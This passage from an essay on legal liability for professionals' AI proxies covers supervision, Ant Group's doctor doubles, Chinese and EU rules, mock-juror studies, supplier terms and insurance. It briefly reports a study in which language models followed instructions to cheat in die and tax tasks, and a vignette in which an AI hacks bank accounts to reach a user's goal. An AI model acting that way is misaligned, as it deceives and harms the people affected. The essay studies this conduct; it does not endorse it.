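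A supervisor can also lose the skill she needs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Still, a lawyer who hasn't answered a deadline question herself for two years may no longer notice a wrong answer.

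Comparable experiments on practising lawyers are scarce, but the court cases over invented citations suggest the same thing. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* didn't check the invented citations, although looking up a case takes minutes.

Review might still be made to work. Liu and Wu's experiment suggests that a well-timed prompt can help. Test cases might help too. Airport scanners sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A supplier could likewise slip a few wrong drafts into a lawyer's approval queue and block them from going out if she approved them. She would then know what share of them she caught, and so would a disciplinary panel deciding whether her review was real.

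### When the same question gets different answers

Testing the proxy before clients use it takes little effort, and nobody is waiting for a reply. But a test is only useful if a proxy that answers a question correctly on Friday will also do so on Monday, when a client asks the same question in different words.

To test that assumption, Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The drop isn't a reliable estimate for a proxy that answers legal questions in text, because the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, and most of the mistakes came from misreading images.

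Chance alone would produce some drop. A system that is right 97% of the time, with each try independent, will be right five times in a row only about 86% of the time. A lawyer who asks her proxy for a filing deadline once and gets the correct date has therefore learned less than she may think. She would learn more by asking it 20 times, as 20 different clients might, sometimes burying the important fact in the middle of a long complaint about a boss. Supervising a proxy well includes asking the supplier for results from repeated tests like these, and rerunning a few of the tests after each update.

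### Firms that don't train their staff

Few firms seem ready for this work. *AI Adoption Is Outpacing How Firms Manage It* (Heidrick, 2026) reports a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, which sells software to law firms. Among respondents, 69% used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier. But 54% of firms had no structured training in AI, and only 9% had a written policy that they actively enforced. The article is sponsored content, and the survey covers AI in general, not proxies. If anything, a proxy requires more preparation from a firm than a chatbot that a lawyer consults.

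An associate may also have no control over the proxy's limits or approvals. Morris would let individual lawyers rely on tools and controls that their firm has approved, unless they see warning signs. The firm's managers would be responsible for vetting the supplier, configuring the system and training the staff. California's guidance requires more of the associate, who must judge for herself whether a supervisor's instruction to use an AI agent is consistent with her duties. She can hardly do that if nobody has taught her how the agent fails.

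## Whether it matters that the proxy is a copy of the professional

A lawyer has much the same duty to supervise a proxy built from her own emails as a program modeled on someone else. But clients may trust the proxy more because it has her name and manner. If it makes a mistake, its supplier can also say that it learned the mistake from her. Both make it easier to hold her responsible. Whether that is fair depends on what the resemblance led the client to believe and how much of the proxy's behavior comes from her.

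### A thousand doctors on one app

The largest group of professionals with AI proxies is probably the doctors on a health app made by Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay. Ant first put AI proxies of nearly 100 doctors on Alipay, as Shen reports in *Ant Group ramps up healthcare presence as ‘AI doctors’ gain popularity*. In June 2025 it launched a separate app, AQ, with proxies of almost 200 doctors, and that December it renamed the app Ant Afu. By March 2026 the app had more than 1,000 proxies and over 100 million users, according to Malay Mail (2026).

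The doubles run on Ant's own medical model, with material from each doctor added. Mao Hongjing, a chief physician in Hangzhou, treats depression, anxiety and sleep disorders. Chen (2025), in *Chinese Fintech Giant Ant Launches AI Health Assistant*, reports that Ant trained his double on 100 hours of his conversations with patients, along with his clinical experience, medical literature and guidelines. Duan Tao, a Shanghai obstetrician, chose his double's material himself. He used textbooks, case studies and content from his social media accounts, which have more than 10 million followers, so that the double would pick up his tone.

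Duan's double had 160,000 patients within half a year, according to Malay Mail. Qian (2025), in *Ant Afu Has Become China's Top AI Health Management App*, gives the same figure as the number of consultations, which could mean fewer people. Either way, Duan can't have read every consultation, because reading 160,000 at two minutes each would take more than 5,300 hours, about five times what a full-time doctor works in half a year.

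Duan says about 70% of patients' questions are basic, often repetitive ones about pregnancy. One user, Wang Yifan, consulted his double when she and her husband disagreed about cooking with wine. The doubles can't prescribe, and Ant says the app is not a substitute for treatment. A patient with noticeable symptoms can move from Mao's double to an online consultation with Mao himself, or book an appointment. Chinese law also requires these limits. The National Health Commission's 2022 rules on online medicine forbid AI software to pose as a doctor or replace one in diagnosis and treatment, and they forbid automatic prescriptions.

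In practice, advice is hard to separate from diagnosis. The app asks follow-up questions as a doctor would, and it can assess photographs of skin diseases. Wang now asks paediatricians' doubles about her baby's rashes. If a double told her a rash was harmless, she would probably take that as a diagnosis, whatever Ant called it.

Ant's description of the double could affect whom a patient can sue. Under China's Civil Code, the hospital normally pays when its doctors are negligent in diagnosis or treatment. If the double neither diagnoses nor treats patients, a patient would struggle to use that rule. She would have to bring an ordinary claim against Ant or the doctor and prove that one of them was at fault.

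### China's rules on digital humans

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on "digital humans", virtual figures that simulate a person's appearance and can also copy a voice or personality. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026), the rules would require a sign containing the words "digital human" to stay on screen throughout. Anyone who builds a digital human from a real person's likeness or voice would need that person's explicit consent. The rules would seem to cover a double that shows Duan's face but not a lawyer's proxy that only writes emails.

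The draft would also make "service users" share responsibility for reviewing content and responding to risks, according to *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026). Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, explains in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026) that the aim is to stop the parties from blaming one another. He describes the principle for dividing responsibility between providers and users as "whoever actually controls it is ultimately responsible".

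It is unclear how that principle applies to a doctor's double. Duan chose what his double learned, but Ant runs the model and can change it for every doctor at once. In Mao's case the company also handled the training data, although Shen reports that the doctors' own teams train the agents. The rules were still a draft in August 2026, when Chen Bing was urging regulators to bring them into force.

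Separate Chinese rules on human-like AI took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction and require providers to remind users that they are dealing with AI. The Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports that question-answering services and work assistants are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. Most professionals' proxies would therefore be exempt. Ant's app is less certain to be, since the company now markets it as an "AI Health Friend".

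### What a name, a face and a voice lead people to believe

A professional who lends her likeness to a proxy gives clients good reason to think she stands behind what it tells them, which strengthens their case for apparent authority. According to Miranda Wang's *The ethics of Ant Afu* (2026), Ant's doubles show the doctor's photograph and take simulated phone calls in an imitation of his voice. An Alipay representative called the doubles "authenticated" and said they helped patients get "authoritative and credible" advice. A patient who sees and hears this would reasonably conclude that Duan has approved what his double tells people.

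A professional's likeness doesn't make her answerable for a proxy if she never consented to its use. In December 2024, fake videos showed Zhang Wenhong, a well-known Chinese infectious disease specialist, promoting protein bars. He hadn't agreed to this, so buyers could hardly hold him to what the videos promised. A business can also be responsible for a chatbot that resembles nobody, as Air Canada was. Likeness mainly makes it harder for a professional to argue that the client should have known better.

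To restore that argument, a disclaimer would have to say what the double can't do, such as diagnose a rash or calculate a deadline, and the double would have to refuse to do it. A notice such as "You are talking to Dr Duan's AI double" tells the patient only that Duan isn't typing, and may even strengthen her belief that he vouches for the answers.

Miranda Wang doubts that standard disclaimers can compete with the experience of "seeing a doctor", especially where real doctors are scarce. About 55% of the app's users live in China's smaller and poorer cities. Her argument is plausible, but she offers no experiment to support it, and one experiment partly contradicts her. In a 2024 article in *Nature Medicine*, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people the same medical advice, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI system or a doctor helped by AI. People trusted the advice less, and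 were less willing to follow it, when the label mentioned AI. But none of the labels named a famous doctor whom the reader already admired, and a double's label mentions both the AI and the doctor.

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in hospitals, where emergency doctors are often independent contractors. A patient who reasonably believes they are hospital employees may be able to sue the hospital for their mistakes. Many hospitals therefore ask patients to sign a form stating that the doctors aren't employees. The form usually helps the hospital, but in *Spiegelman v. Victory Memorial Hospital* (2009), an Illinois appeals court upheld a verdict against a hospital whose patient had signed one, because the jury could have found the form confusing. A judge could likewise ask whether an ordinary person would have noticed and understood a proxy's disclaimer before relying on the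 answer.

Some disclaimers fail however clear they are. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.8, a lawyer may not limit her malpractice liability to a client in advance unless another lawyer represents the client in making that agreement. If the man with the lost claim became a client, a line in the proxy's terms of use would give the lawyer little protection. In England, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, so a disclaimer from a doctor's proxy couldn't do so either.

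### The expert's skill or an ordinary doctor's

Suppose a pregnant woman describes symptoms to a famous obstetrician's double. Most obstetricians would think the symptoms were normal, but the famous one would recognise a rare liver disorder. The double tells her not to worry, and she becomes seriously ill. The double met the standard if the law expects only the skill of an ordinary obstetrician, but not if it expects the famous doctor's own skill.

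The American Law Institute's second restatement of tort law supports the higher standard, because it holds professionals who claim more than ordinary skill to the skill they claim. English law is less settled. In *Duchess of Argyll v Beuselinck* (1972), the judge wondered whether a client who hires an eminent solicitor, presumably for a higher fee, is entitled to more than ordinary competence, but he didn't have to decide.

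The woman chose this double over hundreds of others because it had the doctor's name on it, and the company advertised that name to attract her. But the doctor never claimed that a program had his skill. He might also have needed an examination and blood tests, which no chat can provide, to recognise the disorder.

It would also be hard to prove what the expert would have done. The best witness would be the expert himself, who has a strong incentive to say that he would have missed the disorder too. Under the ordinary standard, other obstetricians can testify about what a competent colleague would have noticed. A sensible compromise is to require at least ordinary competence from every double, and more only if it is presented as having a particular skill, for instance if the company advertises that it can spot rare liver disorders as well as its owner does.

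The man with the lost claim doesn't need the higher standard, because getting a filing deadline wrong falls short of the ordinary one. Showing that her proxy had copied her faithfully wouldn't help the lawyer either, because the mistake would still be careless if she had made it herself.

### How close the copies are

Researchers have mostly tested copies of ordinary people answering surveys. In the best-known study, from 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. The copies matched the person's answers about 69% of the time. The people repeated their own answers about 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and found that the copies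 were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. On the same measure, copies given only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 71%.

Later work was less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with digital twins built from their answers to about 500 questions, in 19 studies that measured 164 outcomes. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were versions built only from basic demographic facts. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

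Accuracy can be high and correlation low because people often agree. If 80 of 100 lawyers would advise a certain client to settle, a twin that recommends settling no matter which lawyer it copies will be right for 80 of them, but it can't be used to identify the 20 who would recommend trial. The personal details did improve the correlation, but the twins were still much less individual than the word "twin" suggests.

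Writing style may be easier to copy than judgment. *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet* (2025), a study of more than 400 writers, found that language models imitated people fairly well in news articles and emails but struggled with blogs and forum posts. A face and a voice are even easier to add. The University of Reading's *AI human avatars* (2025) describes avatars as overlays on existing AI tools, which can't reproduce a person's reasoning. One of its examples is Mark Sewards, a British MP who added an avatar with his voice to a chatbot that answers simple policy questions.

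The survey results suggest that a professional's proxy is most like her on questions where most of her colleagues would agree with her. On hard questions, where clients pay for her particular judgment, it may give a more generic answer in her voice. That is a problem for clients who trust the likeness, and for a supplier that wants to blame every mistake on the person it copied. A newer proxy might be closer to its owner, because the twins in these surveys ran on weaker models than those now available, and nine years of a lawyer's emails may be a better guide to her work than a two-hour interview is to someone's life.

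### Mistakes the copy inherits and mistakes of its own

In *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that the time limit for a job discrimination claim runs from the day the employer tells the employee of its decision, even if the job ends much later. Suppose the employment lawyer has always counted from the last day at work. Her clients happened to file early, so nobody noticed the mistake. Her proxy learns the habit from her emails and gives the man a filing deadline that is two months too late.

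She would have given him the same wrong date herself, and that would have been malpractice. The supplier can fairly say that it delivered the copy she asked for, so she bears the larger share of the blame. The supplier bears some too, because it could have checked its proxies' dates against the law, and because it turned an error she might have made 20 times a year into one her proxy could make every night.

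Supervision by the lawyer wouldn't help much here either. If the proxy had held the message for her approval, she would have approved it, because the date looked right to her. Professionals are poor reviewers of mistakes that a proxy learned from them. A check by a colleague or against an independent table of deadlines would be more likely to catch those mistakes.

Suppose that her emails always gave the right date, but the general model underneath the proxy filled a gap with a wrong one. The man's claim against her hardly changes, because he relied on an answer in her name and couldn't tell which parts came from her. Her case against the supplier is much stronger, particularly if the supplier promised that the proxy would reply as she does. An expert could look for the source of the error by asking the proxy the man's question 20 times with her files connected and 20 times without them.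 If the wrong date appears equally often, her files probably didn't cause it.

An update can turn one kind of proxy into the other. Suppose a professional tests her proxy in March and finds it reliable, and in April the supplier moves it to a new model. The name, photograph and style stay the same, so neither she nor her clients notice that the proxy now reasons differently. If the supplier didn't tell her about the change, she has a good argument that she approved only the earlier version. If it gave her a week's notice and she didn't repeat her tests, she shares the fault.

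### When the professional becomes the maker

In the European Union, a professional could also answer for her proxy as its manufacturer. The new Product Liability Directive treats people as manufacturers if they present themselves as a product's maker by putting their name or trademark on it, or if they substantially modify a product outside the original maker's control and then put it into use.

Tuning a proxy in the ordinary way probably isn't a substantial modification. Under the directive's general test, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also adds to the danger. A supplier of proxies expects its customers to upload their files. A doctor who trained an appointment-booking program to advise patients on their medication probably would be making a substantial modification. Even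 then, she wouldn't be liable for a defect in a part that her changes hadn't affected.

Branding may be the greater risk. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a coffee machine that had started a fire in Finland. The machine carried Philips's name but was made by a Philips subsidiary. The court held, under the older directive, that a company that lets others put its name on a product counts as a producer, even if it doesn't present itself as the maker in any other way. It reasoned that such a company uses its reputation to make the product more attractive.

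That reasoning applies strongly to a famous doctor's double, because his reputation is the main reason to choose it. He could reply that his name identifies whom the double imitates, not who built it. That reply is convincing if the app's own brand is prominent, as Ant's is, but weaker if a doctor sells subscriptions to her double from her own website without mentioning a supplier. If she counts as the manufacturer, a patient injured by a defect could claim against her without proving that she was careless. A lawyer is less exposed, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

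The EU's AI Act gives most duties to the "provider" of an AI system and fewer to the "deployer", who uses it at work. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if she puts her own name on it, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. She also becomes the provider if she substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary one so that it becomes high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping judges research the law but not advising private clients, so a lawyer's proxy normally falls outside the list. A doctor's proxy that diagnosed patients could be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment.

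Even for an ordinary system, the Act defines a provider as someone who develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A professional who commissions a proxy of herself may well fit that description, and would then have to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. It is less clear that uploading files to a standard service counts as having a system developed. The Act itself provides no compensation, and its duties for high-risk systems don't yet apply. Once they do, a breach could help an injured patient prove a defect under the Product Liability Directive.

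### A twin that belongs to the employer

Richard Skellett, an analyst at the British firm Bloor Research, built a text-based copy of himself called Digital Richard. He used ChatGPT to capture his meetings, research, presentations and way of reasoning, according to HRD's *Digital twins are coming. Is HR ready?* The firm now offers a twin to every new employee. One analyst used a twin to manage a phased retirement. Another analyst's twin covered her maternity leave, so the firm didn't hire a temporary replacement.

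Bloor Research's *Digital Me* (2026), a brochure for the product, promises that the individual owns the data, the model and the output, and that a twin is "disclosed, not disguised". Many employers will want to own the twins they pay for, but a twin is partly the employee's work and partly a model of her, and few contracts settle who owns it. Clare Brennan (2026), in *AI ‘digital Twins’ In The Workplace*, notes that English employment contracts often give the employer the rights to an employee's work but rarely mention AI systems trained on the employee's behaviour.

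Ownership is a poor guide to who should answer, though. Suppose an adviser's twin replies to clients during her maternity leave and gives one of them bad advice. Even if she owns the twin, she can't be expected to read its messages while on leave. The firm decided to use it, saved a salary and could have asked a colleague to review what it sent. Andrew Bratt, an employment lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, thinks the question is probably straightforward in employment law, because employers remain responsible for decisions made in their workplaces.

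That settles who pays more clearly than it settles who gets the blame, because the client will remember the adviser's name. If she is a lawyer, her firm's managers have a duty to supervise, and a disciplinary panel should have little reason to pursue her unless she knew about a problem and ignored it. The simplest protection is for the firm to sign the messages with the name of a colleague who is actually at work.

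A twin can also stay in use after the professional leaves the firm. Josh Bersin, a human resources analyst whose own company uses twins, asks in *Arriving Now The Digital Twin* (2025) who owns a senior person's twin when she leaves. Bratt asks whether it may go on dealing with clients as her proxy, and whether she could object that the firm was exploiting her professional persona. The practical danger grows with time, because the twin's legal information stops around the day she left unless her former colleagues update it, and their updates may attribute opinions to her that she never held.

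An English case, *Tower Cabinet Co v Ingram* (1949), suggests when she might have to answer for it. Ingram had left a furniture business he ran with a partner. The partner later ordered goods on old notepaper that still carried Ingram's name, and the seller tried to make Ingram pay. Under the Partnership Act 1890, people who "knowingly" let others present them as partners can be liable for the firm's debts. The court held that Ingram hadn't done so, because he didn't know about the order and had only been careless in failing to destroy the notepaper.

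By the same reasoning, a former partner shouldn't be liable for a contract that her abandoned twin makes without her knowledge. She would be more likely to be liable if she learned that the twin was still writing to clients as if she were there, and did nothing. The firm can't claim ignorance, since it keeps the twin running. An American law firm may also be misleading clients. The bar rules let a firm keep a dead partner's name in its own, but a program that answers questions as that partner gives the impression that he is still advising clients.

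The person copied needs a way to stop the copy from being used. According to the Huanqiu news report *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务*, China's draft rules on digital humans set out what must happen after someone withdraws consent to the use of sensitive personal information. In California, a contract term that lets a digital replica of a person's voice or likeness do her work has been unenforceable since 2025 if it doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically and neither a lawyer nor a union represented her. Legislators had actors in mind, but the statute covers "personal or professional services". It applies only to realistic copies of a voice or an appearance, so a firm could still keep using a text-only copy of a former lawyer to answer emails.

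## Who is blamed and who pays in practice

A good argument about who should answer for the proxy won't help the man with the lost claim if a jury blames him for trusting a chatbot, or if it blames a lawyer who has no money. Courts have decided too few cases about professionals' proxies to show how often either would happen. The best evidence comes from experiments on blame and from suppliers' contracts and insurance policies, which deal with who pays.

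### Doctors who disagree with AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an early experiment on medical AI with mock jurors, people who judge an invented case as if they were on a jury. About 2,000 American adults, recruited in March 2020, read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI system about a drug dose. The system recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning a lower risk of liability.

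*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with American adults in 2023. It added German adults and German doctors because German courts usually rely on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
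|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In these ratings, a doctor who rejected unusual AI advice and gave the standard dose gained no clear protection. This suggests that the law's preference for standard treatment does not deter doctors from following unusual AI advice, contrary to what legal scholars had expected. Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to use the standard dose. Among Americans, the gap in ratings between accepting and rejecting that advice shrank from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the wording of the question also changed slightly.

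In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge two cases in which a radiologist had missed something on a scan. One case was about a missed brain bleed. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), 56% sided with the patient in that case when AI wasn't mentioned. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. When both had missed it, telling people how often the AI wrongly calls a scan clear reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

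In March 2026 the same group reported in *Nature Health* (*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*) that radiologists might be able to reduce their legal risk when they disagree with AI. The study had 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who saw no bleed on a brain scan that an AI system had correctly flagged. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient. When she had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53%) did. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the bleed.

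The penalty may also make doctors too cautious. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says radiologists have reasons not to disagree with AI even when they think it is wrong. Patients then get unnecessary scans and tests that everyone pays for.

These findings apply most directly to a proxy that drafts replies for approval. A lawyer who replaced a correct date in a draft with a wrong one would be in much the same position as the radiologist, and jurors would probably judge her harshly. Having written down her own answer before opening the draft might help her. Approving a wrong date differs from accepting the harmful dose in the chemotherapy case, because reasonable doctors might have chosen that dose, but no careful employment lawyer would choose the wrong deadline.

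None of these experiments included a professional whose AI acted without her. The drop from 75% to 53% suggests that jurors give credit for visible human effort, and the employment lawyer made none on the night the proxy replied. But they might be more lenient with her than with the radiologist because she hadn't ignored a warning. Unlike these participants, real jurors would hear experts from both sides and argue with one another before deciding.

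Surveys suggest that the public, like the licensing bodies, tends to hold the professional responsible. *From Assistance to Autonomy* reports that most people hold doctors responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while doctors more often blame developers and institutions.

### When jurors blame the AI

People tend to blame a user less for harm done by an AI system if he gave it only a goal than if he ordered the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 British and American adults judged a story in which an AI system makes money for its user by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated his blame at 87 out of 100 on average and the AI's at 47. When he had only asked for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the averages were 50 for him and 74 for the AI. In a further experiment,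 adding the developer to the story made people see the user as less of a cause, but it did not reduce how much they saw the AI as one.

The employment lawyer had also set only the goal of answering enquiries. Jurors might therefore put much of the blame on the proxy, and her defence would have good reason to bring up the supplier. But the story involved a bank robbery rather than a wrong deadline, and its user, unlike the lawyer, had no licence and no duty to supervise.

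Jurors who blame an AI have to reassign that blame, because the law gives them no way to hold the AI liable. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where the blame goes. The researchers gave 199 American mock jurors two accidents each from a set of four, which included a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. Among those who passed the attention checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

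One participant's answers about the leaked manuscript show what can happen:

| Party | Share of fault with the AI included | Share without it |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 25% |
| Company that deployed the AI | 40% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | not allowed |

Here the company's share of the blame fell once jurors could no longer blame its AI system. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user. That count includes answers that simply scaled up everyone's share. On a stricter measure that allows for scaling, the figure was 26 of 95 answers (27%). Both percentages are of the answers that had blamed the AI, not of all the jurors' answers.

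This matters to the man, who is the victim, because a juror might think he should have checked the date with a person. In most American states, a finding that he was 25% at fault would reduce an award of $200,000 to $150,000. A few states still apply contributory negligence, under which any fault on his part can defeat the claim.

The lawyer's position in such a case is less clear, because she both uses the supplier's product and deploys it to the public. If jurors saw her mainly as the user, they could shift some of the proxy's blame to her, making her what Elish called a moral crumple zone. If they saw her as the deployer, she would be in the company's position, and the company often avoided part of the AI's blame.

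Nguyen and colleagues also told jurors how their percentages would affect the money, and few changed a finding enough to cross a legal threshold. So a jury is unlikely to change its findings just to make sure the man gets paid. The researchers suggest a narrow exception that would make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable.

### How delegation affects honesty

Handing work to AI may also change how the professional behaves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling game. Participants watched ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a program to do it.

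| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the program | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The results were almost the same in a second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without saying how. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant had to tell the program to report a two as a six, whereas a participant with the dial only had to turn it towards profit. But the researchers counted people as honest only if they set the dial to maximum accuracy, and someone who picked a middle setting may not have thought of it as cheating.

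About 25% of people who wrote instructions in ordinary language said they had asked for some cheating. They asked for no more cheating from AI than from human assistants in the die game, and slightly more in a tax-reporting task. But when told to cheat fully, language models did so about 95% of the time in the die game and about 60% in the tax task, compared with roughly 25% to 40% for humans. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have since replaced, so these rates are a poor guide to how current AI agents behave. The findings about what people asked for are less likely to be out of date.

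Suppose a supplier gives lawyers a setting for how hard the proxy tries to turn enquiries into clients. A lawyer could raise it without telling the proxy to promise too much or send letters too early. If Carro and Lagnado's results also hold for professionals, others would blame her less because she had set only a goal. People may therefore get the least blame when they use the interfaces that most tempt them to accept dishonest results. This supports the professions' insistence that a lawyer answer for how she sets up her proxy, however general her instructions.

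The die game is very different from legal practice. Participants could earn at most 60 cents, and they had no client to harm or licence to lose. A lawyer's settings would also leave a record that a disciplinary panel could examine. The experiment studied dishonesty, so it might help explain an overeager engagement letter but not an honest mistake about a deadline.

### What suppliers' contracts say about mistakes

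Personal AI, a company that builds conversational "Personas" for its customers, puts nearly all the risk of a wrong answer on them. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) make customers solely responsible for reviewing and correcting the output before anyone uses or relies on it, and require them to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The company provides its software "as is", apart from some limited warranties, and denies responsibility for any loss the output causes to customers or anyone else.

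The terms limit what each side can owe the other to the fees for the previous 12 months, and exclude indirect losses. These limits don't apply to gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or wilful misconduct. The company indemnifies customers only against claims that its platform infringes someone's intellectual property, so a customer who has to compensate a client for bad advice gets no indemnity. Customers must indemnify the company if, for instance, material they upload breaches someone's privacy.

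The duty to review makes these terms a poor fit for a proxy that replies at night. A lawyer who lets it answer before she has read the message breaks her agreement with the supplier, even if she bought it to answer unattended. If she sued over the wrong deadline, the supplier could cite that breach in its defence.

Clio's *North American Terms of Service* (2026) put similar responsibilities on lawyers. Clio sells software for running a law practice, including AI features, though it isn't modelled on the lawyer who uses it. The subscriber is solely responsible for the services she sells and any duties she owes her clients. She is also responsible for everything done through her account, which seems to include a letter an AI agent sent while she slept. Clio must give 30 days' notice of a change that materially reduces what the software can do, but may otherwise change features without notice.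 An update that let an agent send email would add to what the software can do, so the terms might not require notice of it.

The Law Society of Alberta, which regulates the Canadian province's lawyers, warns them that an AI platform may limit its liability to what the customer paid. A large law firm may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but a lawyer who signs up online usually can't.

Some platforms also use their terms to try to protect the person whose knowledge the system copies. Ask Ashleigh's *Terms & Conditions* cover "AI Personalities", some of which draw on data from real people. Under these terms, those people aren't liable for what the AI says or does, and the platform disclaims liability for any use of its outputs. If a court enforced both clauses, a user who received bad advice would have no claim against either the person or the platform. Exempting the person is easier to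 defend when they only contributed an interview than when they are a lawyer who offers the proxy to their own clients.

Terms can also determine where a dispute is heard. Evolved Caveman AI's *Terms of Service*, for an AI leadership coach, require users to resolve disputes through private arbitration instead of in court, and to give up jury trials and class actions. Personal AI's earlier terms also sent most disputes with American customers to individual arbitration, but its 2026 agreement sends them to courts in northern California. Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, but it usually leaves no public decision that could help later customers.

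It is uncertain how well these terms will work in court. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, the lawyer Oliver Roberts describes a change in OpenAI's terms as "just a shift in liability" and says nobody knows whether it will be sufficient. Under California law, which governs Personal AI's agreement, courts won't enforce contract terms that excuse fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that this also applies to terms that only cap the damages for a wilful injury. The rule wouldn't cover an ordinary software error.

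### Why the cap doesn't bind the client

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. The lawyer accepted the supplier's liability cap when she subscribed, but the man had never heard of the supplier. If he sued the supplier for negligence, the cap wouldn't reduce his claim, but a court may well dismiss the claim because he lost only money.

The lawyer could easily bring a claim against the supplier under her contract, but the contract caps how much she can recover. The cap therefore protects the supplier well, even though it doesn't bind the man.

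He could still be bound by the supplier's terms if the proxy's chat window had asked him to accept them before he typed his question, because he might then have made a contract with the supplier himself. American courts usually enforce such terms if the website displayed them clearly and the visitor plainly agreed. He would also be subject to the cap if he claimed to be someone the lawyer's contract was meant to benefit, because he couldn't take its benefits without its limits.

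The cap could matter even if a court held both the lawyer and the supplier liable to him. Suppose the court found each of them half responsible, and he collected the full $200,000 from the lawyer under joint liability. She could ordinarily claim $100,000 from the supplier, but Personal AI's cap covers each side's total liability to the other, on any legal basis, so she might get only a year's fees. If he collected from the supplier instead, the same cap might limit the supplier to that amount from her. Whichever of them he collected from could then bear almost the whole loss.

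### Malpractice policies and AI

A lawyer's malpractice insurance covers claims about her professional services and usually the cost of defending them. She pays the deductible on each claim. Most policies cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. They generally don't cover court fines or refunds of clients' fees, so she would pay a fine for citing invented cases herself.

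Many policies don't mention AI. Under these, a wrong deadline given in the lawyer's name would probably count as an error in her professional services. The insurer might argue that a program's reply to a stranger wasn't a legal service by a lawyer, but American courts usually interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. Her insurance application may be a greater danger. If it asked whether AI communicates with clients and she wrongly answered no, the insurer might be able to cancel the policy.

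Insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies cover things like a visitor's fall in the office or a defamatory advertisement. They often exclude professional services already, so the new exclusions hardly affect the man's claim. They could matter if a proxy defamed an opposing party.

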